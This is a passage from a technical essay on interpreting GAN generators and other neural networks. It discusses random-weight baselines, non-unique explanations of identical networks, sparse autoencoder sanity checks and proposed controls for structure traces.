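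Roy and colleagues reply that poor reconstruction is how the extra pressure weakens the latent code, not a separate confounding factor. They also point to three designs with similar errors on a table of credit defaults, whose effects still ranged from 0.157 to 0.183. That range is small, though, and the measure doesn't distinguish a decoder that is hard to influence from one that learned little. Advice about which design to choose clearly doesn't carry over, since the β-VAE did reasonably well on shapes but badly on tables.

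Another of their results applies directly to GAN generators. To measure how much of an input's effect passes through a layer, they changed the input but held that layer at its original activations. In a plain stack of layers, holding any layer this way blocks the whole effect, so every layer appears to carry 100% of it and the test can't rank them. A causal test of a plain generator therefore has to change only part of a layer, as the ablation of 20 units does.

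### Layers with meaning built in

A designer could avoid much of this work by giving hidden states a meaning from the start. Yang (2026) argues for this in language models in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*. The proposed model has several checkpoints between input and output, each with a value that people can read and change. In one example, a customer-service system states a refund amount at a checkpoint, and a person can correct it before the system acts. The later steps depend on the stated value, so changing it has a defined effect.

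Yang argues against analysing finished models because the tools add errors and rarely give systematic control. *GAN Dissection* is a modest counterexample, since ablating 20 faulty units improved many pictures with almost no drawbacks. Yang could answer that this fixed only one type of fault in one generator. Yang's own proposal includes no experiments, and Yang acknowledges that nobody has yet built a symbolic vocabulary broad enough for a general-purpose model.

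In the GAN that Allen-Zhu and Li trained to generate images of churches at several resolutions, each hidden layer produces a small picture that anyone can inspect. This comes close to showing what the layer passes on, but the next layer receives the full activations, not just the picture. Passing on only the picture would let people inspect everything the next layer receives, though the generator would then lose any useful information that doesn't fit in the picture.

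## Would an untrained or differently built generator give the same account?

A generator with different weights can produce the same output for every noise vector and still have a different structure at a hidden layer. The untrained case is less clear. Lu and colleagues do not report searching for structure in an untrained copy of their generator, and the closest evidence, from theory and language models, is mixed.

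### Heavy tails from random weights

The search labelled layer four as sparse coding, a structure with heavy tails, and random networks can have heavy tails before any training. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, studied fully connected networks whose weights are independent Gaussian numbers. They proved that, for a fixed input, the value X of any unit in layer l satisfies

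P(|X| ≥ x) ≤ a exp(−x^(2/l)),

up to a rescaling of x, and that no bound of this form with a larger exponent holds. At layer one the exponent is 2, as for a Gaussian. At layer two it is 1, and at layer five it is 0.4, so extreme values become much more common with depth. The theorem covers ReLU and other nonlinearities that grow in proportion to their input in at least one direction.

The simplest case is a chain with one unit per layer, no nonlinearity and an input of 1. If the weights are standard Gaussian, the unit in layer l is a product of l of them and has kurtosis 3^l, which is 9 at layer two and 243 at layer five. *Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019) shows the tails also growing heavier with depth in a simulated ReLU network of 100 layers.

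In this theorem, though, the weights vary and the input stays fixed, whereas a structure trace keeps one set of weights and draws new noise. In the chain, fixed weights make every unit a constant times z, so every layer is exactly Gaussian. The unit in layer five has a kurtosis of 243 when the weights vary and 3 when the noise varies. So we can't use the theorem to predict what the structure search would find in an untrained generator.

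The effect would also be hard to notice in a generator as wide as theirs. If each layer has 256 units instead of one, still without a nonlinearity, the kurtosis at layer five drops from 243 to about 3.1. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021) note in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* that hidden units approach a Gaussian limit as layers get wider. At any finite width the tails still get heavier with depth, but in wide layers the difference is mostly in values too rare to appear among a thousand samples.

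### What random ReLU layers do to noise

Random ReLU layers do change the noise when the weights stay fixed. At layer two of a random network without biases, the units' nonzero averages already account for about 32% of the mean square pre-activation. Call this share s. In wide layers, the share at the next layer is approximately

[√(1 − s²) + s(π − arccos s)] / π.

It rises to about 49%, 60% and 68% in layers three, four and five, so the cloud of samples moves further from the origin, relative to its size, at every layer. As a result, if the data are not centred, the structure search could detect clusters even in an untrained generator.

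The share s is also the typical cosine similarity between a layer's responses to two independent noise vectors. Hyun and colleagues found similarities close to 1 in the early blocks of their transformer generator. The formula doesn't apply to transformer blocks, which work differently from these layers, but measuring the similarity in an untrained copy would show how much of it comes from the architecture.

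Sparse activations seem to depend more on training. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their church generator's activations were sparser after training than at random initialisation, so the architecture alone can't explain the increase. After training, the channels within a patch also had no strong positive correlation.

The change could be fairly simple, however. More negative biases make activations sparser regardless of what the units respond to, so sparsity doesn't show that the units have come to represent edges, colours or anything else.

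### Interpretable features in random transformers

The most direct comparison of trained and random networks comes from language models. Researchers often study these models with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations by adding up a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. This resembles the grammar's sparse coding formula, but the set usually contains far more directions than the layer has units.

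Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, while others had each trained weight matrix replaced with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. A separate language model wrote a description of each feature and then had to pick out the words that activated the feature, using only that description.

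In the larger models, these descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The trained network had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers replaced each word's usual vector in the trained model with a new random one every time the word appeared, and the scores fell close to chance.

In random networks, though, a feature tended to respond to one or a few specific words at every depth, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. Heap and colleagues concluded that the usual scores miss this difference, not that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

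Random layers may simply preserve structure that text already has. The Gaussian noise fed to a GAN generator has no such structure. But Heap and colleagues also passed Gaussian vectors through a random two-layer network, which is close to an untrained generator. A sparse autoencoder could describe the outputs almost as sparsely as when the inputs had sparse structure built in. Heap and colleagues did not determine why.

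This makes it harder to predict what the structure search would return for an untrained generator. In a wide random network, individual pre-activations are usually close to Gaussian as z varies, but a search for sparse descriptions may detect departures from a Gaussian in the layer as a whole. If the search labelled layer four of an untrained generator as sparse coding, the same label in the trained generator would be little evidence of what training did.

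Linear readouts need a different control, because the images from an untrained generator contain no windows or beds to label. A researcher could feed the same noise vectors to a trained generator and an untrained copy, then use a linear readout of the untrained copy's activations to predict what appears in the trained generator's images. The readout's accuracy would measure how accessible random layers alone make that information.

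### Two generators with identical outputs

Even a trace that depends entirely on training may not be the only one compatible with the data. Take the earlier function that turns a single Gaussian number into two clusters:

c(z) = −1 + ReLU(10z + 1) − ReLU(10z − 1).

Two generators, A and B, both compute this function. They have the same architecture. Each has two hidden layers of two units, with 13 weights and biases to set.

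| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer pre-activations | 10z + 1 and 10z − 1 | z and −z |
| Second-layer pre-activations | c and −c | 10z + 1 and 10z − 1 |
| Output | ReLU(c) − ReLU(−c) | −1 + ReLU(10z + 1) − ReLU(10z − 1) |
| Distribution at layer two | two clusters | one Gaussian |

In A, the first hidden layer computes the two ReLU terms in the formula for c, and the second layer combines them into c and −c. The output is ReLU(c) − ReLU(−c), which equals c. In B, the first layer splits z into ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), whose difference is z. The second layer uses that difference to compute 10z + 1 and 10z − 1, and c appears only at the output.

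The outputs agree for every z, so no test of the samples can distinguish A from B, even if the researcher knows which noise vector produced each sample. At layer two, about 92% of A's samples are at two points, (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the rest lie on the line between them. B's samples form a single Gaussian along a line. A perfect structure search would correctly find clusters for A and a low-rank Gaussian for B.

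A trace can therefore be accurate for one network even though the data don't require a network to work that way. Lu and colleagues found clusters at layer two of their generator, but even if those clusters are real, another generator could match the same target without them. To claim that GANs tend to form clusters early, one would have to show that training usually produces networks like A.

Many training methods penalise large weights, but such a penalty would do little to decide between A and B. If we rescale the units of A and B, without changing the output, to make the sum of their squared weights as small as possible, the minimum is 3 × 1600^(1/3), or about 35.1, for both. Including the biases in the sum would favour A slightly.

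### Different controls for the same pictures

The noise inputs of a generator are ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose a generator uses one Gaussian number, z₁, for the pose of a face and another, z₂, for the lighting. Define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The numbers u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. A second generator could take them as inputs, recover z₁ and z₂ in its first layer, and produce the same distribution of faces. In that generator, changing either input alters both pose and lighting.

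Locatello and colleagues proved a much more general result about learning disentangled representations, in which each number controls one independent property of the data, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). For any model with two or more independent inputs, there is a second model that produces the same data but mixes all the inputs. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), a thesis that restates the theorem, explains that changing any one input of the first model changes every input of the second. A representation that is disentangled for one model is therefore entangled for the other, and it is impossible to tell from the data which model produced them.

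*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the result holds even with unlimited samples, so more data would not help. It also connects the theorem to earlier work on nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from nonlinear mixtures and has the same problem.

Despite the theorem, researchers can find the direction that controls pose in a particular generator by choosing z and observing the image. But another generator trained on the same photographs may not have a separate direction for pose. EigenGAN's directions, for instance, differed between training runs.

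### Many explanations for one small network

A researcher can inspect the hidden layers of A and B and see how they differ. But several explanations can sometimes fit even a single network whose every weight is known. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check a very large number of possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

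The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give all the right answers by themselves, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

There are so many partly because the same unit can represent different gates, depending on which outputs count as "off" and which as "on". For example, a unit that adds two binary inputs outputs 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if only 0 counts as "off", and AND if only 2 counts as "on".

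They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places that might store each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a candidate, they replaced the stored values with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches across the two algorithms, so an explanation could pass this causal test without being unique.

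The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Generators might also have fewer interpretations because they produce many output values at once, but the experiments don't test that.

Logic gates are also easier to reinterpret than distributions. The structure search compares probabilities, and moving a threshold can't turn a single Gaussian into two clusters. The interpretation is still ambiguous when several formulas score almost equally well, as with sparse coding and the dependent GSM.

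### How flexible may an interpretation be?

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined the same kind of causal test when the researcher can first transform the activations with an alignment map, a reversible function that translates a layer's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. Such maps are usually linear. They proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm can pass the test on any network, under a few assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network solves the task.

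In experiments, flexible maps also worked on networks that could not do the task. The researchers tested language models with random weights on sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is the name of someone mentioned earlier. An alignment map reached 100% accuracy on the causal test. In a small, untrained network with random weights, the most flexible map still passed over 80% of tests for an algorithm that compares pairs of inputs.

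Generator B's second layer contains z, so a flexible enough readout could compute c from it and produce generator A's two clusters. Those clusters would reflect the readout's computation more than B's. No readout can recover z from A's second layer, because most noise vectors have merged into two points there. A therefore breaks the theorem's assumption that different inputs produce different activations, and many ReLU generators may break it too.

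The structure search is much less flexible than these maps because it fits a fixed list of formulas directly to the activations. But the choice of formulas is an assumption, and a different grammar could produce quite a different trace.

### Can extra assumptions single out one account?

Researchers usually reply to these results that assuming more about the network or the data can restore uniqueness. Locatello and colleagues accept this, arguing that real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit and that researchers should state such assumptions openly. The 2020 commentary lists supervision, such as labels for some of the properties, as another way to restore uniqueness. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem relies on both kinds of help, because the target network is sparse and each training example includes the image at every resolution.

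Requiring linear maps is one such assumption, and it has some support. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues tested over the course of training, linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy only when training was complete, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to trust linear maps for this reason but could not justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes outperformed the model, so they may have learned part of the task.

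Testing on new cases also helps. When the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences, the flexible map failed, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names instead of a general feature of the network.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) showed how important it is to choose the right assumption. The researchers generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, then trained four types of sparse autoencoder to recover the directions.

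When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions, and one of them found only 3. The fourth type, which allows exactly 20 active features for each sample, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real language models, the fourth type recovered only 43%. The others recovered 7–9%, though they still explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth type's strict assumption led to the right directions when it suited the data, but a high explained variance didn't show whether a type had found them.

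Interventions rule out some accounts, such as one that says a layer's clusters affect the output when changing them has no effect. But the 159 matches for XOR all passed their causal tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest combining several criteria, and ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. If the goal is to predict or control a network, two explanations that both work may be good enough. This is a fair defence of switching off faulty units to improve a generator's pictures, but a weaker defence of a structure trace, which is meant to describe how a generator builds its samples.

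### Controls for a structure trace

Four controls would make a trace like Lu and colleagues' much more informative.

1. Untrained copies. The researcher should run the search on the generator before training, and on a copy in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replace each trained weight matrix. The second copy matters because training can change the overall size of the weights. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, it resembled the trained model more closely than the network before training did. Only labels that differ between the trained generator and both copies are good evidence of learned structure.

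2. Several seeds. The researcher should retrain the generator from different random starting weights and report the full sequence of labels for each run. Ten runs would be a reasonable start, though even if all ten had clusters at layer two, the true rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. Repeating the search on each trained generator would show how much of the variation comes from the search itself.

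3. Matched architectures. Generators with different depths and widths should learn the same target equally well before anyone compares their traces. If clusters always appear at layer two, whether the generator has five layers or eight, they may be a general stage in building the distribution. If they move or disappear, they probably depend on the design.

4. Data of known structure. The researcher should train the same architecture on plain Gaussian data with the same covariance as the dependent GSM target. If layer four still looks like sparse coding, the target's heavy tails can't be the reason. The search also needs a test on networks whose hidden layers are known, for example by hiding generators A and B inside layers of 256 units.

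The known networks in the last control should be about as complex as the real one. In an easier test with planted features, Heap and colleagues' sparse autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly once the sparsity penalty was right. Korznikov and colleagues attribute earlier successes of this kind partly to the small number of features, typically about twice the number of dimensions in the space. Their own test used 32 times as many features as dimensions.

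Researchers can also randomise the tool instead of the network. Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' weights at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. In a structure search, researchers could similarly replace the neural guider's suggestions with random rules and check whether the final labels change.
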